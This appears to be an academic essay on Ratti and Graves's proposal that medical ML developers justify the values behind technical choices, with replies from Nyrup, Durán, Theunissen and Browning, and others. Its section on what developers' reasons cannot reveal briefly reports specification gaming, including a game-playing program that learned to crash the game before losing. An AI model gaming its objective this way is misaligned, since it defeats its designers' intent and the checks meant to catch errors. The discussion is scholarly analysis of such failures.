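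Ratti and Graves discuss two pairs of measures, sensitivity with specificity and precision with recall (another name for sensitivity), and say there is "no technical rationale" for choosing among them. Yet in the same passage they recommend measures on technical grounds: precision for finding a few relevant documents among millions, and specificity for identifying healthy people when a disease is common. The table shows why this is sensible. Setting B has a specificity of 99%, but its precision is below 50% because healthy patients vastly outnumber ill ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

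Technical reasons also bear on the choice of threshold. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the two settings break even when a missed case is 0.04(1 − *p*) / 0.20*p* times as bad as a false alarm. The 0.04 is the extra share of healthy patients that Setting A wrongly flags, and the 0.20 is the extra share of ill patients it finds. In a hospital with 100 ill patients in 10,000, the break-even ratio is 19.8. In a hospital with 1,000 ill patients in 10,000, it is 1.8. The same team, judging a missed case to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, should therefore choose B in the first hospital and A in the second.

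So the team can calculate the best choice once it has fixed the ratio of harms, but it cannot calculate the ratio itself. Medical research can help by showing how quickly the untreated disease progresses or how often the follow-up test injures someone, but somebody still has to decide how many healthy people it is acceptable to frighten for one earlier diagnosis. Ratti and Graves are right that developers should state this judgement openly. In their examples, avoiding false alarms matters more when the disease is not threatening and follow-up is costly, and avoiding missed cases matters more when the disease is serious or contagious and early treatment works.

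Ratti and Graves mistakenly list sensitivity and specificity as measures of calibration. If the developers halved every risk score and also halved the threshold, the software would flag the same patients, so its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. But scores that had been accurate would now be half what they should be. A regulator who took good sensitivity and specificity as evidence of calibration would miss this error.

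Stating a ratio also does not make it acceptable. Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, takes it as settled that ML involves values and asks how to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. One answer, which Streppel takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not count directly as reasons for accepting a claim. A team could then demand stronger evidence because patients might die, but could not declare its tool safe because the hospital needs one. Ratti and Graves mention this distinction in a footnote and set it aside as hard to apply. It is hard to apply in some of their cases, such as deciding what counts as representative data. But a regulator will need some way to reject a reason, and Ratti and Graves offer only the general test of whether a choice serves the tool's purpose. Streppel proposes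 a similar test but adds that a tool must suit its users. For example, an accurate medical system can do harm in a new region if doctors there trust it too much or too little.

### Earlier frameworks and admitted limits

Others had asked for the reasons behind a design before Ratti and Graves. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, criticised equating explanation with after-the-fact accounts of a model's decisions, which they thought could mislead the public about the norms built into the model. Their "design explanation" covers a system's goals, the reasons for its design and the values that guided it, and Ratti and Graves find this idea similar to their own. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas had argued in 2018 for documenting the values and constraints that shape how developers conceive a problem, build a model and use its outputs.

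Ratti and Graves object that both groups discuss mainly social and ethical values, as if everyone agreed about the technical ones. This is a fair reason to discuss both kinds of value, though the difference from Loi and colleagues looks like one of emphasis, since explaining a design choice would presumably include giving the technical reasons for it.

They make an exception for Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who listed 67 values in ML research, including technical ones. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team took the most highly cited papers from two leading ML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and marked each value they found in the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, sentence by sentence. The annotators' agreement scored 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratti and Graves complain that this work does not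 sufficiently connect the values to specific technical choices. This is a real limitation, because researchers may praise simplicity in an introduction even if it affected no setting in their model. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science but only abstracts, where technical choices are even harder to see. Ratti and Graves do connect choices with values, but mostly through brief examples, and they never follow one real tool through all six stages.

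Ratti and Graves admit that they describe values mostly as trading off against each other, although values can be related in other ways. Better records from poor districts, for instance, could improve both inclusiveness and accuracy. They also drew their list of values from their own professional experience, and acknowledge that "introspection is not a substitute for a real methodology", at least in the long term. They hoped to improve the list through interviews and by observing developers at work.

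The last of the three limits is that Ratti and Graves write as if one person made every decision, whereas real teams negotiate. This may be the most serious limit for a regulator, because members of a team can agree on a threshold for different reasons. Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the reasons that move people and the reasons that would justify what they do. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing home company votes for more elderly care in order to make money, while citing inequality in public. A company might likewise raise an alarm threshold because quieter software sells better, and then write in its application that frequent false alarms exhaust nurses. The stated reason could be sound, and a regulator could test it. But Ratti and Graves also want developers to be transparent about the values that shaped their choices, and for that the regulator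 would need to know about the sales motive.

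## How the proposal has been received, challenged and developed

Most philosophers who cite Ratti and Graves's article do so briefly, and nobody seems to have published an article-length reply. The criticism appears in short comments and in the work of philosophers who were working on the same problem.

The philosopher Thomas Grote mentions the article only in passing, in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). He complains that theories of reliable medical AI do not say how to test a tool or how accurate it has to be, and credits Ratti and Graves with "some progress" for describing the risks at each stage of development. The credit is generous, since they specify no test or minimum accuracy. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, discusses their proposal at more length and partly disagrees with it. Ratti's later papers cite the article mainly for examples.

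### What developers' reasons cannot reveal

The most serious objection comes from the philosopher Rune Nyrup, who in 2022 examined several proposals for making the values in ML visible. He was not writing about Ratti and Graves, but one of the proposals he examined, by Selbst and Barocas, resembles theirs.

Nyrup calls a decision value-laden if someone with the same evidence could reasonably have decided differently and the options differ in their effects on things people care about. A decision can be value-laden even if the developer had no values in mind. For example, a team that accepts a default setting without thinking has made a value-laden decision if another reasonable setting would have missed fewer cancers.

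He then distinguishes retrospective from prospective value transparency. Retrospective transparency means telling people which values motivated or influenced a decision. Prospective transparency means telling them how relying on the result could affect what they care about, and which values would justify relying on it. A conflict-of-interest statement is retrospective because readers learn from it who paid for a drug trial, which is at best indirect evidence of how the drug will affect them.

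Retrospective transparency works well for problem formulation, the step where developers turn a vague goal into something a computer can calculate. Suppose a company wants software that picks good job applicants, and the developers define a good employee as one with high sales. If they have to explain this choice, they will probably say that sales figures are easy to obtain. Anyone reading the explanation can see that the definition leaves out teamwork.

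The proposal works less well for inductive risk. Developers can say how heavily they weighted missed cases against false alarms, but they cannot report harms they did not foresee. Nyrup's example is software that selected American patients for extra health programmes. Its developers used spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients tended to have less spent on them than other patients who were equally ill, so the software ranked them too low.

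Testing might miss this. For example, two patients might be equally ill, but one has $10,000 of spending and the other $6,000. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Its developers will find no error if they check its predictions against spending records, because those records contain the same disparity. They need separate data on how ill the patients are.

Documentation would help somewhat more here than Nyrup suggests, because using spending to represent need is also a choice about problem formulation, which Ratti and Graves would require developers to write down and defend. A reviewer who knew that some groups receive less care for the same illness could object before any hospital used the software, but one who didn't might find the developers' reason sensible.

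Developers' reasons help least with specification gaming, where a system satisfies its formal goal in a way its designers did not intend. One game-playing program learned to crash the game just before it lost. In medicine, the skin-cancer model relied on rulers in photographs. Its developers did not choose the ruler as a sign of cancer, so they had no reasons for using it that they could document. Nyrup thinks prospective transparency is also of limited use here, because someone has to notice the problem before they can warn others about it.

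### How far Ratti and Graves can reply

Ratti and Graves could answer that they require developers to explain how a choice contributes to the tool's purpose, as well as to record their motives. That explanation is partly a claim about what the tool will do, so their proposal is less retrospective than the ones Nyrup criticises. But it still covers only the effects that developers intended or thought to consider.

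Ratti and Graves's better reply is that their proposal does not replace performance tests and includes monitoring after release. A team could test the skin-cancer model on photographs without rulers. Documentation might even prompt this test if it recorded that doctors tended to put a ruler beside lesions that already worried them. If the team missed the problem, monitoring might show that accuracy fell in clinics that did not use rulers.

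I think this is enough to defend the whole package, but the tests are then doing most of the work.

Monitoring is also slow to detect the most serious mistakes. If the software clears a cancerous lesion and nobody takes a biopsy, the clinic may not learn about the cancer for months, and may never connect it with the software. A regulator can use developers' reasons to decide what to test, but good reasons are not evidence that the model has learned nothing strange.

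### Explaining the institution

In *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning take up the question of why a doctor should rely on a tool, which Ratti and Graves set aside. They answer that doctors need an "institutional explanation", an account of what the people behind a tool were trying to achieve, how clinicians influenced the design, and how the institution will keep the tool accurate.

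They give the example of one author's friend, who had been through gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because software predicted that it would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not tell her how the software had been trained, which cancers it handled best or when it had last been evaluated, so they could not help her judge the prediction as she weighed it against the misery of more treatment.

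A hospital that followed Theunissen and Browning would ask many of the questions about data, measures and values that Ratti and Graves want regulators to ask. It would also want evidence that engineers and clinicians had tried the tool together on site, because a tool that works well on good images may fail in a clinic. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs, but it often could not read the poorer ones that nurses took in clinics.

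The hospital would need a schedule of audits too, because a good explanation can go out of date. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, when the alternatives were also poor. They think hospitals could no longer justify it eight months later, because the virus and the patients had changed and doctors knew much more. Ratti and Graves include monitoring as a stage, but this example suggests that developers should also revisit the reasons they gave at earlier stages.

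The two proposals differ more over trust. Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy scores to a consent form before surgery, which reassures patients only because they already trust the medical profession. This may fairly describe doctors and patients, but a regulator has to be more suspicious. Other people's trust depends partly on its checks, and a company can describe its good intentions convincingly while building a bad tool. Reasons tied to particular technical choices give the regulator more to check.

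Theunissen and Browning also use the pneumonia case to argue that a readable model would probably not have helped the "befuddled doctors", because it would only have shown that asthma was the main factor. In the actual case, a readable rule alerted the doctors to the problem, which counts against this argument. Close collaboration did solve the problem, as Theunissen and Browning recommend, but the doctors needed something readable to discuss.

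### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, asks when anyone is justified in believing what an algorithm produces. His answer, computational reliabilism, is that the output must come from a system that tends to produce correct results over a suitable range of cases. People can judge this without seeing inside the model, by looking at "reliability indicators" of three types:

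- **Technical performance:** how developers handled the data, validated the system and dealt with errors, and whether similar methods have worked before.
- **Scientific practice:** whether people with the right expertise shaped the system, and whether it draws on established knowledge.
- **Social scrutiny:** whether other scientists have debated the results and agreed on when to accept them.

Durán uses a notorious study of faces to show why technical performance is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán still rejects the system because its categories have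 no connection with what researchers know about crime. This argument is a useful addition to Ratti and Graves's test of whether a design serves its purpose, because it gives a regulator grounds for rejecting the purpose itself.

His third type of indicator covers what happens after a result comes out. Scientists used a system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, but others warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system's suggestion, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. A regulator reading only the developers' account of their design would have missed this debate.

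Durán is sympathetic to Ratti and Graves and treats documented motives as one sign of reliability. But he wants to count the expertise of doctors and chemists who never write code, and he points out that complete documentation is not always available. Even when it is available, it may leave out the small disagreements and unspoken habits that influenced the system.

Incomplete documentation is a limited problem for the proposal, because Ratti and Graves want reasons only for choices that make a difference, not for every line of code. Unspoken habits are a bigger problem. Ratti and Graves rely on Ratti's earlier argument that researchers make many decisions by experience and educated intuition. If he is right, developers may be unable to state their real reasons, and what they write for a regulator may be a tidied account put together afterwards.

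A regulator has to approve or refuse a tool, and Durán's approach is harder to turn into that decision than Ratti and Graves's. Grote called an earlier version of it too vague to be informative, and objected that it could count a model as reliable merely for being slightly better than a poor predecessor. The 2026 version has many more examples, but Durán admits that it leaves open how to rank the indicators and what to do when they conflict. Ratti and Graves's six stages at least give reviewers an order in which to ask questions, although they don't set how many bad answers should lead to a refusal.

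### Specifying values and choosing between them

Ratti has since developed the account of values in a different setting. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who worried that opaque computer systems were pushing people out of the centre of science. Ratti argues that people still shape these systems through their technical choices, and he divides the judgements involved into two kinds.

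Value specification means deciding what a vague value amounts to in practice. Developers may agree that a system should use few computing resources, but they can measure this by elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations or the number of passes through the training data. Value choice means deciding which value to favour when two conflict, as when records from a poor district make the data more representative but less complete because they contain many gaps.

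One of Ratti's examples of specification is the F-beta score, which combines precision and recall in a single number. Developers choose beta, and a higher beta gives more weight to recall. The two alarm settings in the earlier hospital example show how much this can matter:

| | Setting A (90 found, 495 false alarms) | Setting B (70 found, 99 false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| F-beta with beta = 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
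| F-beta with beta = 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Two teams could both report choosing the setting with the best F-beta score and still choose different settings, because they used different values of beta. A regulator would therefore need to know the value of beta and the reason for it. Separating the choice of beta from the choice of setting makes it easier to see what a developer has left out, though the 2022 article already contained the elements of this distinction.

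In the chapter, Ratti also argues that using ML can change what people value, whereas in 2022 Ratti and Graves mostly described developers putting their values into tools. Cancer biologists traditionally want to explain how a disease works, but large ML models are much better at sorting tumours into types, so biologists who use them may come to favour classification over explanation. Similarly, a hospital team might begin by asking who would benefit from intensive care and end up predicting who will die, because that is what its records and methods allow. The team's stated purpose would then match the tool very well, and a reviewer would have to ask whether the purpose had changed along the way.

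Ratti claims only that scientists have partial control, and he notes that control does not guarantee success. People can make value judgements throughout a project, and so influence its result, without judging well.

### From drug trials to learning ensembles

In August 2026 Ratti and Zuchowski returned to London's comparison with drugs, which Ratti and Graves had rejected because doctors use ML tools as instruments. They defend a version that compares testing a drug with building an ML system. They call this a generative analogy, one that suggests a way to do research. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code that translates a four-letter alphabet into one of twenty letters. Gamow's comparison was useful because it gave biologists a strategy to try.

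This strategy comes from work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman on how a chemical becomes a treatment. Researchers have to find out what dose to give, when, to which patients and for what result. London and Kimmelman call this organised body of information an intervention ensemble. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for ML with three dimensions, drawing on published guidelines for reporting medical AI studies.

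| Dimension | What developers document and justify | A failure it could help expose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Intended users, hardware and software, sources and quality of data | Covid-19 software that probably relied on how patients were positioned for chest X-rays |
| Performance | Measures of accuracy, uncertainty, results for subgroups, trade-offs between errors | X-ray software that did badly on patients from underserved groups |
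| Function | The tool's effect and purpose, and evidence that one serves the other | Pneumonia scores that did not suit decisions about who needs care |

Ratti and Zuchowski also distinguish two kinds of reliability. A system has ensemble-reliability if it consistently gives adequate outputs in its original setting, and use-reliability if it does so in a new one. The distinction addresses a problem Grote had raised for London's view: researchers often expect a drug's effects to carry over from a well-designed trial, whereas an ML model may fail in another hospital in the same city. With a learning ensemble, a hospital could compare its cameras, patients and staff with those for which the developers built the tool. Ratti and Zuchowski do not say how close the match has to be.

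Their best new evidence for documenting data comes from cancer research. In 2020 a team reported that ML could identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes, with accuracy between 95% and 100%. The team had classified 7.2% of the DNA fragments from human tumours as non-human because they matched the standard human genome poorly. But tumour DNA mutates heavily, so a fragment that matches poorly may still be human, and databases of microbial DNA contain mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes in the results had never been found in people before. Another team showed in 2023 that these errors invalidated the findings. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, but people who understood where the data came from had good reason to be suspicious.

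Ratti and Zuchowski keep much of the 2022 proposal. They still think performance figures are insufficient, want developers to justify their steps, and use effect and purpose functions. They cite the earlier article once, on choosing between pairs of performance measures. But they do not make the disclosure of values a central demand, and they write more for practitioners deciding whether to rely on a system than for regulators.

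They are also more careful about what justification can achieve. They list 14 components of a learning ensemble and say whether each gives positive reasons to expect good outputs or only helps to rule out known failures. Nine only help to rule out known failures, including all three that consist of justifying a metric, a trade-off or a purpose. This fits Nyrup's objection well. Once people know that a model can rely on rulers in photographs, a team can explain how it prevented this, but the explanation offers little protection against a shortcut that nobody has discovered.

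The discussion of the pneumonia case has changed in the same direction. In 2022 Ratti and Graves said that the fault could be discovered only by explaining how the model was built. Ratti and Zuchowski say that documenting the effect of aggressive treatment "could have shown" that the scores were unsuitable, which is much easier to defend. They also give explainable AI a modest role in catching shortcuts, but deny that anyone must fully understand a model before relying on it.

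Ratti and Graves had hoped to replace introspection with interviews and observation of developers at work. They do not appear to have published such a study as of December 2026, and neither Ratti's chapter nor his paper with Zuchowski reports interviews or fieldwork. Using published guidelines makes the list of things to document less dependent on the authors' own experience. But guidelines list what developers should report, and an observer would still have to find out how teams make these choices and whether they can explain them honestly.
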